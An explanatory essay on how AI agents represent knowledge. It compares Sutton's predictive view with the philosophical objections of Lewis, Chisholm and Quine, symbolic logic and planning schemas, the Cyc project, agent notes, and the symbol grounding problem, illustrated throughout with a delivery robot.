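In a building with four junctions and six corridors, where three corridors meet at each junction, no route can cover every corridor exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved that such a route is possible only if at most two junctions have an odd number of corridors, and here all four do. If the robot's log showed such a route, an engineer would look for a fault in the log rather than doubt the theorem. So a prediction about what the robot will observe can fail while the theorem remains true. Predicting the output of a proof-checking program has the same problem, because the program may have a bug.

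Sutton exempts mathematics on the grounds that it is true in any world. The philosopher W. V. Quine rejected that sort of exception in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that mathematics and logic belong to the same connected system of beliefs as geography, and that experience could lead us to revise any part of it. He pointed out that people had already proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, a law of logic, to simplify quantum mechanics. If Quine is right, Sutton needs another reason for the exemption.

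The robot can learn a lot about the receptionist by predicting her behaviour, such as whether she will answer curtly. But annoyed people can be polite, and if the robot asks how she feels, her answer may be a white lie. Adding more predictions about her behaviour doesn't settle whether she is annoyed, because her behaviour depends on several states of mind. If she believes her parcel is in the office, for example, she will go there only if she wants it and thinks the door is unlocked.

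Nothing one can see or touch in Amsterdam makes it the capital, and even the parliament is in The Hague. The robot therefore has to look the answer up, as with the building's opening date, and a misprint would make its prediction false even though its belief is true. Still, restating the belief as a prediction loses less of its meaning here than it does with the parcel. Forging every record of yesterday would not change what happened, but if Dutch lawmakers, officials and citizens all came to treat Rotterdam as the capital, it would be the capital. Predictions about what those people would say and do therefore come close to the meaning of the belief, while a prediction about one reference book is only evidence for it.

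### Lewis's terminating judgments

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis worked out a theory of this kind long before anyone proposed it for robots. In a book of 1946 he described what he called terminating judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* gives their form, which in its simplest version is:

> If S, then if A, it would be the case that E.

S is how things appear, A is an action, and E is the experience that would follow. For example, if I seem to see a doorknob and seem to reach out and grasp it, I will seem to feel something hard and round. These parts correspond closely to the state, policy and outcome in Sutton's predictions. Lewis used "seem" so that each part would describe only experience, which he thought a person could not be mistaken about. For the robot, the action would be the command it sends to its motors, not the turning of its wheels.

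Like the predictive camp, Lewis tied knowledge to behaviour. He held that only an active being can have knowledge, and he thought this emphasis on action separated him from the logical positivists, who also explained meaning through verification.

Lewis contrasted terminating judgments with judgments about objects, such as "there is a doorknob in front of me". He held that a judgment about an object is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of conditionals about experience. There is always another test to try, so nobody can verify it completely, but a few tests can make it practically certain. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that there is a doorway ahead. It expects to reach carpet 95% of the time if there is a doorway and 5% of the time if there isn't. One drive that reaches carpet raises its confidence to 95%, and a second, independent test with the same probabilities and a positive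 result raises it to 99.7%. Its confidence rises quickly because it would rarely reach carpet without a doorway.

Lewis applied the theory differently to different items in the table. He thought that truths that merely spell out our concepts make no predictions, so experience can neither confirm nor refute them. For the past, he started from present recollections. He counted these as somewhat credible just because we seem to remember them, and as more credible when they support one another. He also thought that we can't directly verify another person's experience, but can imagine it by empathy and find indirect support for it. We imagine the receptionist's annoyance, not our own future observations of her.

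Lewis was less concerned about private differences that don't affect what people do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)*, an hour feels long to one person and short to another, yet they can arrange to meet at the end of it because both understand it as sixty minutes. This shared understanding is enough for a robot that schedules deliveries, but not for one that has to judge whether somebody is upset.

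### A doorway ahead and a dead motor

Roderick Chisholm, who had been Lewis's student at Harvard, published an objection in 1948. Suppose the robot is facing a doorway, but its wheel motor is dead and it doesn't know this. It sends the command to drive forward and waits for carpet, and its floor sensor goes on reporting tile. The doorway is still there. Chisholm's argument, applied to this case, goes as follows:

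1. Suppose that "there is a doorway ahead" implies, by itself, "if I send the forward command, I will sense carpet".
2. Adding a premise never cancels an implication. So the doorway together with any other fact must imply the same thing.
3. The doorway and a dead motor can exist together, and then the robot sends the command and senses tile.
4. Therefore the doorway did not imply the prediction.

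Chisholm's own example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, was a red object. "This is red" does not imply that redness will appear, because under blue light it won't. For Lewis's doorknob, the fact that breaks the implication could be that the person's fingertips are numb.

A prediction can also come true when the fact it is meant to express is false. If a robot with a dead motor faces a wall, its prediction that it won't bump into anything comes true because it never moves, even though its path is blocked.

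Adding "if my motor is working" does not repair the prediction, because that condition is about an object and Lewis wanted to explain beliefs about objects in terms of experience alone. The condition therefore needs a translation too, perhaps "if I send the forward command, my wheel counter will go up". But the counter could be broken, and a condition about the counter would need another translation, and so on.

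### Lewis's reply and what it cost

Lewis replied the same year in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relied on the word "probably", which he had already put into his conditionals. The rule in the second step of Chisholm's argument doesn't hold for probabilities. Suppose the robot's motor works on 99% of its drives, and with a working motor the robot gets through a doorway onto carpet 96% of the time. The chance of carpet after a doorway is then about 95% overall, but zero if the motor is dead. Both figures can be right, so the dead motor doesn't refute the prediction that a doorway will probably lead to carpet.

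The reply is correct about probability, but it doesn't restore the translation. If the robot were moved to a badly maintained fleet in which the motor fails on half of all drives, the chance of carpet would fall to 48%, even though the doorway hadn't changed. The 95% therefore depended on both the doorway and the motor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether people learn the probability from experience or whether it is part of what "doorway" means. If they learn it, they must already be able to tell when there is a doorway ahead and when the motor is working, which is the knowledge Lewis hoped to explain. If it is part of the meaning, then so is the low probability given a dead motor. Either way, an unstated assumption about normal conditions remains.

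Chisholm concluded that the justification of our perceptual beliefs doesn't depend on translating them. If someone spontaneously takes herself to be seeing a doorknob, she already has some justification for believing it, unless she has reason to doubt it.

### Beliefs that face experience together

Quine, who had also studied at Harvard when Lewis taught there, took a more general lesson from such cases. He held that a typical statement about physical objects "has no fund of experiential implications it can call its own", as Quine wrote in 1969. Only a large enough group of beliefs implies anything about what we will observe. When the robot expects carpet, it is relying on at least these:

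- There is a doorway ahead.
- The motor works.
- The floor sensor works.
- The office still has a carpet.
- Three seconds is long enough to get there.

If the robot doesn't detect the carpet, at least one of these is false, but the failure doesn't show which. The robot could check the current in its motor, but that check relies on the current sensor. To correct its own knowledge, the robot has to work out which one was wrong. If it always attributed the failure to the doorway, it would delete good doorways from its map whenever its motor failed.

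Some corrections are still more sensible than others. Quine observes that we prefer to disturb the system of beliefs as little as possible. Some experiences would lead us to give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street and leave physics alone. He describes such beliefs as near the edge of the system, where it meets experience, but he means only that we are more likely to revise them.

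The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the most serious earlier attempt at a full translation in 1928. He started from sensory experience and logic, including the whole of mathematics, and defined a surprising number of sensory concepts. But for physical objects, he proposed assigning qualities such as colours to points in space and time so as to get the simplest world compatible with experience, and revising the assignments as experience grew. Quine thought this was a good sketch of how science works, but he also saw that it never translates "this quality is at this place" into statements about experience, because where to put a quality depends on the whole set of assignments.

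### Conditioning on the whole state

A defender of modern predictions can reply that Chisholm's objection works only when the "if" leaves something out. Sutton makes every prediction conditional on the agent's state and behavior. If the robot's state includes a reading of its motor current, it can learn that the chance of carpet is 96% when the motor draws current normally and zero when it draws none. If no sensor reveals the fault, the right forecast is the average over both cases, 95%. A dead motor on one drive doesn't make any of these predictions false, so in that sense they escape the objection.

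They escape it by not translating beliefs one at a time. A robot that knows its motor is dead makes the same forecasts about driving forward whether it faces a doorway or a wall, with no chance of carpet or a bump. The difference has to appear in other forecasts, such as what the camera will show if a person walks on ahead, or what will happen after a repair. Which forecasts represent the doorway therefore depends on the condition of the rest of the robot. This is very close to Quine's conclusion, with probabilities added.

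The word "state" can also hide the difficulty. In his note of 2000, Sutton assumes for concreteness that the world is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. That state already includes the doorway and the dead motor. Predictions from it can be exact, but they can't explain what it is to know about the doorway, because they take the doorway as given. A real robot has only the state it can work out from its experience, so its predictions have to average over whatever it can't detect.

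The choice between predictions and symbols also affects how easily knowledge can be updated. Suppose a robot knows 40 doorways and its motor becomes weaker. With symbols, an engineer can change one fact about the motor, and the program can recalculate every journey. A robot that stores separate forecasts may have to relearn how long each doorway takes to get through. Forecasts that share a feature for motor strength could all adjust together, but only if the robot has learned how that feature affects travel time.

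### What a prediction lacks as a sign

*Making Meaning*, by Alex Kearney and Oliver Oxton, reaches a related conclusion from Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs. For Peirce, a sign involves an object, something that signifies it, and an interpretation. In the paper's example, smoke signifies a campfire, and someone who sees it concludes that there are people in the forest. But smoke can also come from a fire started by lightning, so the observer has to decide what this smoke means by applying a general pattern, such as "campfire" or "forest fire", to the particular case.

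Kearney and Oxton divide the process of making meaning into Sensation, Perception and Generality, their names for three categories in Peirce's work, and look for each one in a GVF. The raw observations supply Sensation, and the learned estimate supplies Perception because it relates what the agent senses, what it does and the signal it predicts. They find nothing that supplies Generality. A GVF merges all the agent's experience of a situation into one expectation, so the agent can't use it to recognise that the wall it has just hit is the same one it hit 10 and 100 steps ago. They conclude that predictions are essential to making meaning but not enough for it.

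One of Lewis's examples supports the first half of that conclusion. He imagined someone who learns Arabic entirely from an Arabic dictionary. This person would know how the words relate to one another but could not apply any of them to the world, because definitions alone do not connect words to experience.

The second half is convincing for a single GVF, but less so for a large set of them. Whether two bumps involved the same wall can affect what the robot observes later. If it scratches the wall, drives round the building and comes back, it should find the scratch on that wall and not on an identical one next door. A robot could predict this if it kept track of where it had been, but it would need a memory and many connected predictions, including some built on other predictions. Kearney and Oxton suggest a similar remedy, a model that relates many predictions to each other so that the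 agent can compare situations. They blame the lack of abstraction on how researchers have structured these systems, not on how the systems learn. They don't build the model, but it would consist of predictions, so their argument counts against isolated predictions and leaves open whether an agent could manage with predictions alone.

Kearney and Oxton also consider theories of signs that don't require Generality. Someone could adopt one of these and declare that GVFs have meaning, but, as they point out, this wouldn't make the robot any better at reasoning about objects.

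### The strong claim and the weak claim

"Knowledge is prediction" has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a piece of knowledge about the world is only a set of predictions about the agent's own experience. This is Ring's hypothesis, and Sutton makes the same claim in his later slides. In the weak version, a piece of knowledge must affect what the agent predicts, perhaps only in combination with other things it knows.

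Quine accepted something close to the weak claim and rejected the strong one. He called the conceptual scheme of science "a tool, ultimately, for predicting future experience", but he denied that we can define physical objects in terms of experience. He compared physical objects to irrational numbers such as the square root of 2. Even if we cared only about fractions, it would be easier to get from one law about fractions to another by reasoning as if irrational numbers existed too. Similarly, the robot could use the entry d1 to get from one forecast to the next without d1 being shorthand for any list of forecasts.

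Chisholm's objection defeats the strong claim if we apply the claim to one belief at a time. The objection is weaker against a version that equates everything the agent knows with the whole set of its predictions, because that version includes beliefs about the motor. The parcel is a harder case for this version. If every trace of yesterday has gone, including the robot's own memory, the same predictions hold whether or not the courier came. A defender can reply that nobody then knows whether the courier came, so the predictions leave out no knowledge. That is a fair answer about knowledge, but "the courier came" and "the courier did not come" still differ in meaning.

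In 2000, Sutton more cautiously proposed only that "much if not most" of our knowledge takes this form. A few beliefs that can't be restated as predictions don't refute that claim, though nobody seems to have tried to measure the proportion. He also suggested, more boldly, that such predictions are what philosophers call concepts. Chisholm's argument does bear on that suggestion, because the concept of a doorway doesn't determine any of the robot's predictions about driving without additional facts about the robot.

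None of the objections refutes the weak claim, but it is easy to satisfy. Any belief can affect a prediction if we add the rule "if that is true, the next door will be open". To exclude such tricks, we have to consider only what the agent already believes. An engineer could then test an entry by deleting it and checking whether any forecast changes. If Connects(d1, hall, office) were deleted, the robot would no longer forecast that it can reach the office through d1. Deleting "Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands" would change none of the forecasts of a robot that only carries parcels around one building. An entry written in symbols can pass this test as well as a learned forecast can, so the weak claim gives no reason to prefer either form for storing knowledge.

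## Writing knowledge in symbols people can read

People can write in logic that every wet floor is slippery, which they can't express as a forecast. They choose a vocabulary, use it to state facts and rules, and give these to a program that works out what follows.

### Vocabulary, rules and inference

The vocabulary consists mainly of constants, which name individual things such as d1 or the hall, and predicates, which name properties and relations. The predicate Doorway applies to one thing, and Connects relates three. The choice of predicates limits the distinctions that rules can make. If an engineer uses the single predicate Closed for both shut and locked doors, no rule can make the robot push the shut ones and go round the locked ones.

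A fact fills the places with constants, as in Connects(d1, hall, office). A rule uses variables, which can stand for anything, and quantifiers, which fix how many things the rule covers. The quantifier ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". Here is a rule for the delivery robot:

> ∀d ∀r ∀s ( Doorway(d) ∧ Connects(d, r, s) ∧ Unlocked(d) → CanReach(r, s) )

In English, if an unlocked doorway connects one room to another, the robot can get from the first to the second.

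Suppose builders finish a new wing overnight, and the office manager enters Doorway(d57), Connects(d57, office, lab) and Unlocked(d57). The program substitutes d57, office and lab for d, r and s, finds that all three conditions hold, and concludes CanReach(office, lab), even though the robot has never been near d57. A learned forecast might also carry over to the new doorway if the robot's features have similar values there, but the rule applies whatever d57 looks like. For the same reason, a mistake in the rule affects every doorway. This rule mistakenly ignores whether the doorway is wide enough for the robot.

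Quantifiers also remove an ambiguity in English. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same form, but all Swedes share one king but not one mother. In logic, the first begins "there is a king such that for every Swede" and the second "for every Swede there is a mother". A robot that learns that every room has a key needs to know whether all the rooms share one key before it fetches one.

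Most everyday rules have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus give an example in which a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the program has to decide whether the person is smiling. Its six rules include that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people smile when they are happy. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Each step is valid, but the rules are only usually true, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Longer chains of such rules are less reliable. If a conclusion needs six rules, and each holds 95% of the time independently of the others, all six hold only about 74% of the time.

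### Correcting a program by telling it something

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, illustrate what people gain from explicit knowledge by comparing two programs that print the colours of things. Both give the same answers, including the wrong answer that the sky is yellow. In the first program, each colour is part of a printing command. The second looks up each colour in a separate list of facts, such as colour(grass, green). Anyone who spots the error can correct one line of that list, and a different program can reuse the list for another purpose.

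Levesque and Brachman call only the second program knowledge-based, because people can read its list as claims about the world and the list also determines what the program does. A programmer's comment meets only the first condition, because people can read it but correcting it doesn't change the program's behaviour.

McCarthy's Advice Taker, presented at a symposium in 1958 and published in 1959, was meant to change its behaviour when people gave it new statements. McCarthy and Minsky described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence gives an order, such as "turn left at the plant", which is useful for one trip. A declarative sentence states a fact, such as "the accounts team has moved to the second floor", which the robot can use on every later trip and when answering visitors' questions.

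McCarthy's example was a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. From premises about where things are and about walking and driving, the program should conclude that he should walk to his car. McCarthy deliberately left out the premise that one can drive from his home to the airport, because a county with n places would need n(n−1)/2 such statements, and people don't memorize them all. A building with 50 rooms would need 1,225 such statements, but a list of doorways and a couple of rules would give the same information.

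The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, since a taxi might be cheaper or the man might cancel his flight. He also doubted that any program with millions of facts in memory could pick out the relevant ones. McCarthy replied that he had simplified on purpose, and that he meant the logic to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises. This is a reasonable answer to the first objection, but the second has proved harder to answer because the time a program needs to find a chain of reasoning can grow enormously.

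### The table that filled up

Planning also requires knowledge of what actions change. Programs often get it from action schemas, which are templates that list what must be true before an action, what becomes true and what stops being true. Sutton reproduces a standard example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a program stacks blocks on a table. On(b, x) means that block b is on x, and Clear(x) means that nothing is on x. This is the textbook's first attempt at a schema for moving b from x to y:

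| Move(b, x, y) | |
|---|---|
| Must be true first | On(b, x), Clear(b), Clear(y) |
| Becomes true | On(b, y), Clear(x) |
| Stops being true | On(b, x), Clear(y) |

The schema is correct for moving a block onto another block, which has room for only one. But when y is the table, the schema deletes Clear(Table), so the program treats the table as full after one block is moved onto it.

In the textbook's problem, C is on A, B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If we tell the program that the table is clear at the start, the faulty schema still gives the right plan, so an engineer who tested it only on this problem would not find the fault. The plan first moves C onto the table, and the schema wrongly marks the table as no longer clear. It then moves B from the table onto C, which marks the table as clear again, and finally moves A onto B.

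Now suppose that the tower is standing, a fourth block, D, is beside it on the table, and the program has to put A and B on the table. Two moves are enough. But the first move marks the table as full and so rules out the second, and the program needs three:

1. Move A from B to the table. The table is now "full".
2. Move D from the table onto A. The table is "clear" again.
3. Move B from C to the table.

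Another three-move plan puts D on top of itself in the second step, because the schema doesn't require b and y to be different. If we add that requirement and remove D, the program finds no plan.

The textbook fixes this by restricting Move to cases where b and y are both blocks and b, x and y are all different. It also adds a schema, MoveToTable(b, x), which has no condition about space on the table and doesn't delete Clear(Table).

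People had to notice the error by thinking about what tables are like. The program couldn't find it by checking its statements against each other, because none of them contradicts "the table is full". Carrying out the plan wouldn't have exposed it either, because all three moves succeed and the robot never tries the move that the schema wrongly forbids. A robot that fails to get through a supposed doorway can learn from the failure, but an overcautious rule produces no failures. To find the error, the robot would need a way to measure free space and a reason to look at a table it has already marked as full. Early planning programs couldn't do this because, as Sutton points out, they had no sensing or acting, and nobody ever executed their solutions.

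### One more operator

A richer language lets people write down more exceptions and special cases, but it can make reasoning much slower. The rule about doorways is written in first-order logic, which has predicates and quantifiers over things. No program can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a theorem. Levesque and Brachman add that if we remove the quantifiers, a program can always find the answer, but the worst cases would probably take too long.

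Much of the computation that reasoning requires comes from incomplete knowledge. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example of knowing that one of two statements is true without knowing which. If a parcel is either in the office or in the lab, the program may have to reason through both cases, and ten such parcels give 1,024 combinations. A simple database avoids this because it cannot express "or" and records either one location for each parcel or none.

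A small change to a language can greatly affect how long a program takes to reason in it. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) studied languages for describing types of things, and asked how long a program needs to tell whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. If it must, the second description subsumes the first, as "room" subsumes "room with a door". Programs use this test to organise their knowledge. As Doyle and Patil explain, a program classifies a new concept by placing it below the concepts that subsume it and above the ones it subsumes.

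The smaller of their two languages has three operators, which the delivery robot could use like this:

- AND combines descriptions, as in "a room that is also a laboratory".
- SOME requires at least one of something, as in "a room with at least one door".
- ALL restricts every one of them, as in "a room all of whose doors are wide".

To test for subsumption, the program splits both descriptions into parts. For each part of the supposedly more general description, it looks for one part of the other that guarantees it. The number of steps grows with the square of the length of the descriptions, so the test is fast.

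The larger language adds only RESTR, which allows descriptions like "a room all of whose *automatic* doors are wide". Now compare these two:

> X: a room all of whose doors are wide
>
> Y: a room all of whose doors are automatic, and all of whose automatic doors are wide

Anything that fits Y must fit X, but no single part of Y guarantees that all the doors are wide. The program has to combine two parts, and in longer descriptions it may have to combine many. Brachman and Levesque proved that, with RESTR, questions about whether one sentence built from "and", "or" and "not" implies another can be translated into questions about subsumption. A method that was always fast for subsumption would therefore be fast for those questions too, and computer scientists strongly believe that no such method exists. With 50 basic statements, checking every combination of true and false takes 2⁵⁰ checks,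 over a quadrillion, whereas a method whose work grew with the square of the number of statements would take about 2,500 steps.

Designers can't rely on intuition to predict which additions will make the test slow. Brachman and Levesque also tried adding two operators that allow descriptions like "a person with at least two grandchildren". This seems like a bigger change than adding RESTR, yet the test stayed fast.

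These results describe the worst case, and many real questions are easy. Whether the worst case matters depends on how long one can wait for an answer. A mathematician with an open problem may let a program run for months, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining before it goes out can't wait. Levesque and Brachman reject the argument that the robot will do well enough on average, because nobody seemed able to define an average case. One solution is to use a less expressive language. Biomedical vocabularies, for example, use a lightweight logic called EL, in which reasoning remains tractable.

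### Cyc and the people who kept it up

Cyc's builders wanted to represent nearly anything that people say to each other, including what one person believes about another's beliefs, so they chose a logic even more expressive than first-order logic. Lenat (1995) lists some of the facts they entered: nobody eats while asleep; noses are usually visible, but hearts aren't; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Books rarely state such facts because every reader already knows them.

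To find this knowledge, Cyc's staff read ordinary text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. One example was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know the wet head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. A staff member would write this down, generalise it to something like "animals have heads", and check that it was normally true. Generalising saved a great deal of work. Lenat and Marcus estimate that it would take about 100 million separate rules to state that 10,000 kinds of living things, such as moose and mice, don't overlap. The team instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

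Even so, the job was huge. In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By 1995 the team had entered about a million statements by hand, according to *CYC*. By 2017 the project had used some 2,000 person-years, close to his higher estimate, but Cyc had about 24 million statements, nearly a hundred times his minimum, and was still incomplete. Lenat and Marcus conceded in 2023 that its knowledge was often not deep or broad enough.

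Cyc's expressive logic made reasoning slow, so Cyc stored the same knowledge in several forms and used more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. For example, to answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general program would have to follow a chain of places, each inside the next. A specialised one works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat reports that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Cyc was therefore still subject to the trade-off that Levesque and Brachman described, because it kept the expressive language but gave up any guarantee of finding an answer that its knowledge implies.

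In 2001, Sutton criticized projects like Cyc for accepting the need for human maintenance. He argued that it is hard to get people to use the same terms and mean the same things by them. He also thought that attempts to find one scheme to classify everything kept turning up more cases that didn't fit than cases that did.

When Cyc detected a conflict between a new statement and an old one, its team could assign the two to different contexts. For example, Cyc could name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and report that there are none in the real world. By 2023 it had about 10,000 named contexts, but people still had to decide which context each statement belonged in. Lenat and Marcus also report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent. This is good evidence for Sutton's worry, since it suggests that hiring more people isn't enough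 to keep a growing knowledge base in order.

Evidence about what Cyc achieved is thinner. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat considered it ready for practical use after 31 years. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, on links between genetic mutations and diseases. Statistical analysis produced many such links, most of them noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as one from a mutation through a protein to bone loss. Such a chain often implied something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, that researchers could check in the patients' records. Cyc's readable knowledge therefore produced predictions that data could contradict. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of the explanations held up.

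Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, puts the project's cost at 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, so outsiders had little evidence by which to judge it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed. Cyc's disappointing record is therefore strong evidence about the cost of entering common sense by hand, but weaker evidence about how useful such knowledge would be in an open system that others could test.

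In 2023, Lenat and Marcus argued that Cyc could still supply what language models lacked. People rarely write down what everyone knows, such as that people believe cats can breathe, so a model trained on text may miss it. Cyc could generate millions of such statements for training, or check a model's output for errors. Marcus had made a similar case against *The Bitter Lesson* in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He argued that Sutton's examples of general methods succeeding came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. His evidence included GPT-2, a language model that placed clothes left at the dry cleaner's "at my mom's house". That evidence is weaker now, because later models have picked up a great deal of common sense from text without anyone entering it as rules. Their progress supports Sutton's view of how to acquire knowledge, but it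 doesn't settle how people can inspect that knowledge or correct one piece of it.

### Graphs, notes and skills

The aim behind Cyc persists. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), a group of more than 30 researchers, write that a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource is still a goal of AI. Meanwhile, agents built on language models often keep knowledge in simpler forms that people can open and edit.

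A knowledge graph is a collection of links such as "d1 leads to the office". Lenat and Marcus class knowledge graphs among the fast but less expressive representations, because they have no variables or quantifiers. A graph can record where doorways d1 and d57 lead, but it can't express the rule about every doorway, so a separate program has to supply that rule.

Language models can help write formal statements, but people or programs must check the results. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's language the question of whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The answer looked almost right, but it had the date touching the object, and several predicates were wrong. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so the example is weak evidence of how often they make such mistakes, but it shows that a statement can look right to a casual reader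 and still mean something absurd. Lenat and Marcus proposed having Cyc repair such drafts and test whether it could already prove or disprove them.

Many agents skip the formal language and store ordinary text. They may have notes from earlier jobs, rules to follow, and written instructions for particular tasks, often called skills. Software puts the relevant text into the language model's input before the model chooses what to do. If the delivery robot worked this way, it might have this note:

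> The office door sticks. Push twice before you report it as locked.

Anyone in the office can write or correct the note, and nobody has to invent a predicate for sticking. This is close to what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker, except that the model doesn't deduce its action from the note. It may overlook the note or apply it to the wrong door. If another note contradicts this one, there is no inference engine guaranteed to detect the conflict.

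An agent that writes its own notes can also repeat the mistake about the table. Suppose the robot fails to open the door once and writes "The office door is always locked". From then on it takes the side corridor and every delivery succeeds, but it never tries the door again, so it never collects evidence against the note. With the times in the earlier planning example, the corridor route takes 60 seconds, while trying the door first takes 38 seconds on average. The false note adds an average of 22 seconds to each delivery, which a developer who measured only the success rate wouldn't notice. To find the delay, the developer would have to run the same deliveries with and without the note and compare the times. A member of staff who uses the door every day could find the mistake by reading the file.

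## Connecting readable symbols to the agent's experience

Staff can check the note about the locked door because they know which door it refers to and what "locked" means. The robot needs a way to connect those words to its camera images and motors. People can label examples for it, the robot can derive symbols from its own skills, or a language model can propose symbols for it to test.

### Harnad's dictionary

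In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the missing connection the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself, when usually their only meaning is what people read into them. His example, which *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) retells, is trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, much like Lewis's Arabic dictionary. Harnad thought someone who already speaks another language could do this with difficulty, since codebreakers have managed something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on what they know about the world. Someone with no first language could never do it. A program that has only Doorway(d1) and some rules is like the person with no first language. It can get from "doorway" to "opening" and from "opening" to "gap in a wall", but it can't connect any of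 these words to an actual doorway.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's solution, which uses two kinds of representation that aren't symbols. An iconic representation is close to a copy of the sensory input, and the agent can compare two of them to tell two doors apart. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish a category from everything else, so the agent can use it to recognise both as doors. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features. The names of such categories are the elementary symbols, and descriptions that combine them are grounded through them. In his example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after hearing that it is a horse with stripes. Similarly, a robot with detectors for doors and push bars doesn't need another for "a door with a push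 bar". It is less clear how to define "private" or "overdue" in terms of what a camera can detect.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes Harnad's problem from John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Many people take Harnad's problem to be an elaboration of Searle's, but Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI and expected a solution, whereas Searle's argument also applies to neural networks. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) points out that adding cameras and microphones wouldn't satisfy Searle. An engineer can therefore leave Searle's problem aside, because improving the robot's sensors or detectors wouldn't count as progress on it.

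### A detector for each concept

The most direct way to ground "doorway" is to have people label a few thousand images and train a classifier on them. The robot then asserts Doorway(d1) when the classifier detects a doorway.

A classifier can score well in testing and still be wrong most of the time when it reports that something is present. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of the images that show a doorway and 95% of those that don't, and that one image in 50 shows a doorway. Out of 1,000 images, it will detect 19 of the 20 doorways and also report 49 that aren't there, so 49 of its 68 reports, or 72%, are false. Taking several images of the same place helps with random errors, but if the classifier mistakes a tall mirror for a doorway, it will probably do so in every image.

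A detector like this is grounded, but people still have to find its mistakes. The same was true of the chair detector, which Sutton wanted the agent to correct by trying to sit. These tests would turn it into what he calls a "sittable thing" recognizer, which would accept a sturdy table and reject a chair with a broken leg. A robot that has to keep its knowledge correct and also talk to people needs both labels and tests, and the two will sometimes conflict.

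### What a shared vocabulary requires

Kambhampati and colleagues list three tasks in building an interface that people can use. The first is collecting the concepts. Developers can ask users, take terms from a knowledge graph, extract them from documents about the subject, or use scene-graph software, which labels the objects in an image and the relations between them. By sharing databases of these concepts, developers can spread the effort over many systems.

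The system then has to ground each concept in the same things its users do. Labels from crowd workers are usually good enough for everyday words, because people mostly agree on what those words mean. Specialised terms need examples from the people who use them. If staff call the waist-high gate at reception "the front door", a detector trained on other people's photographs of front doors won't find it. Some errors will remain, so a program that uses the symbols has to allow for them or ask the user when something doesn't fit.

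The last task is to notice when a concept is missing. Suppose the manager shows the robot some good and bad deliveries to teach it not to use the office door during meetings, but the robot has no concept of a meeting. Most meetings happen in the morning, so it may infer that it should avoid the door before noon. Kambhampati and colleagues call this problem particularly tricky, and suggest that the system should never become completely certain of what it has inferred. One of their systems flags its vocabulary as possibly incomplete when it can't find an explanation using its existing concepts. That would catch an obvious gap but not the missing concept of a meeting, because "before noon" fits most of the examples.

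When the system detects a possible gap, it can highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter and ask a person to name what those parts have in common. A very capable system might use concepts that people have no word for. It would then have to teach people those concepts, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from tutoring software.

They also describe two systems that use a shared vocabulary to learn from people. In EXPAND, a person helps train an agent that works directly on pixels. The person names the relevant objects and an ordinary object detector finds their pixels, so the person doesn't have to draw a box around the relevant part of every image. SERLfD learns robot tasks from demonstrations, which are often ambiguous. If someone steers the robot past a plant and through a door, the plant may be a landmark or just something in the way. SERLfD assumes that the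 demonstrator was aiming for certain named goals and waypoints, and learns which of them matter.

### Symbols from the robot's own skills

*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) argues that the grounding problem is bound to arise when people design a symbol system first and then apply it to a robot. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) starts instead with what the robot can do. It assumes that the robot already has a set of options, such as "go through the door", and works out which symbols the robot needs to plan with them. It defines a symbol as the name of both a test and the set of states that pass it. For planning, the important sets are the states in which each option can start and those in which it can end.

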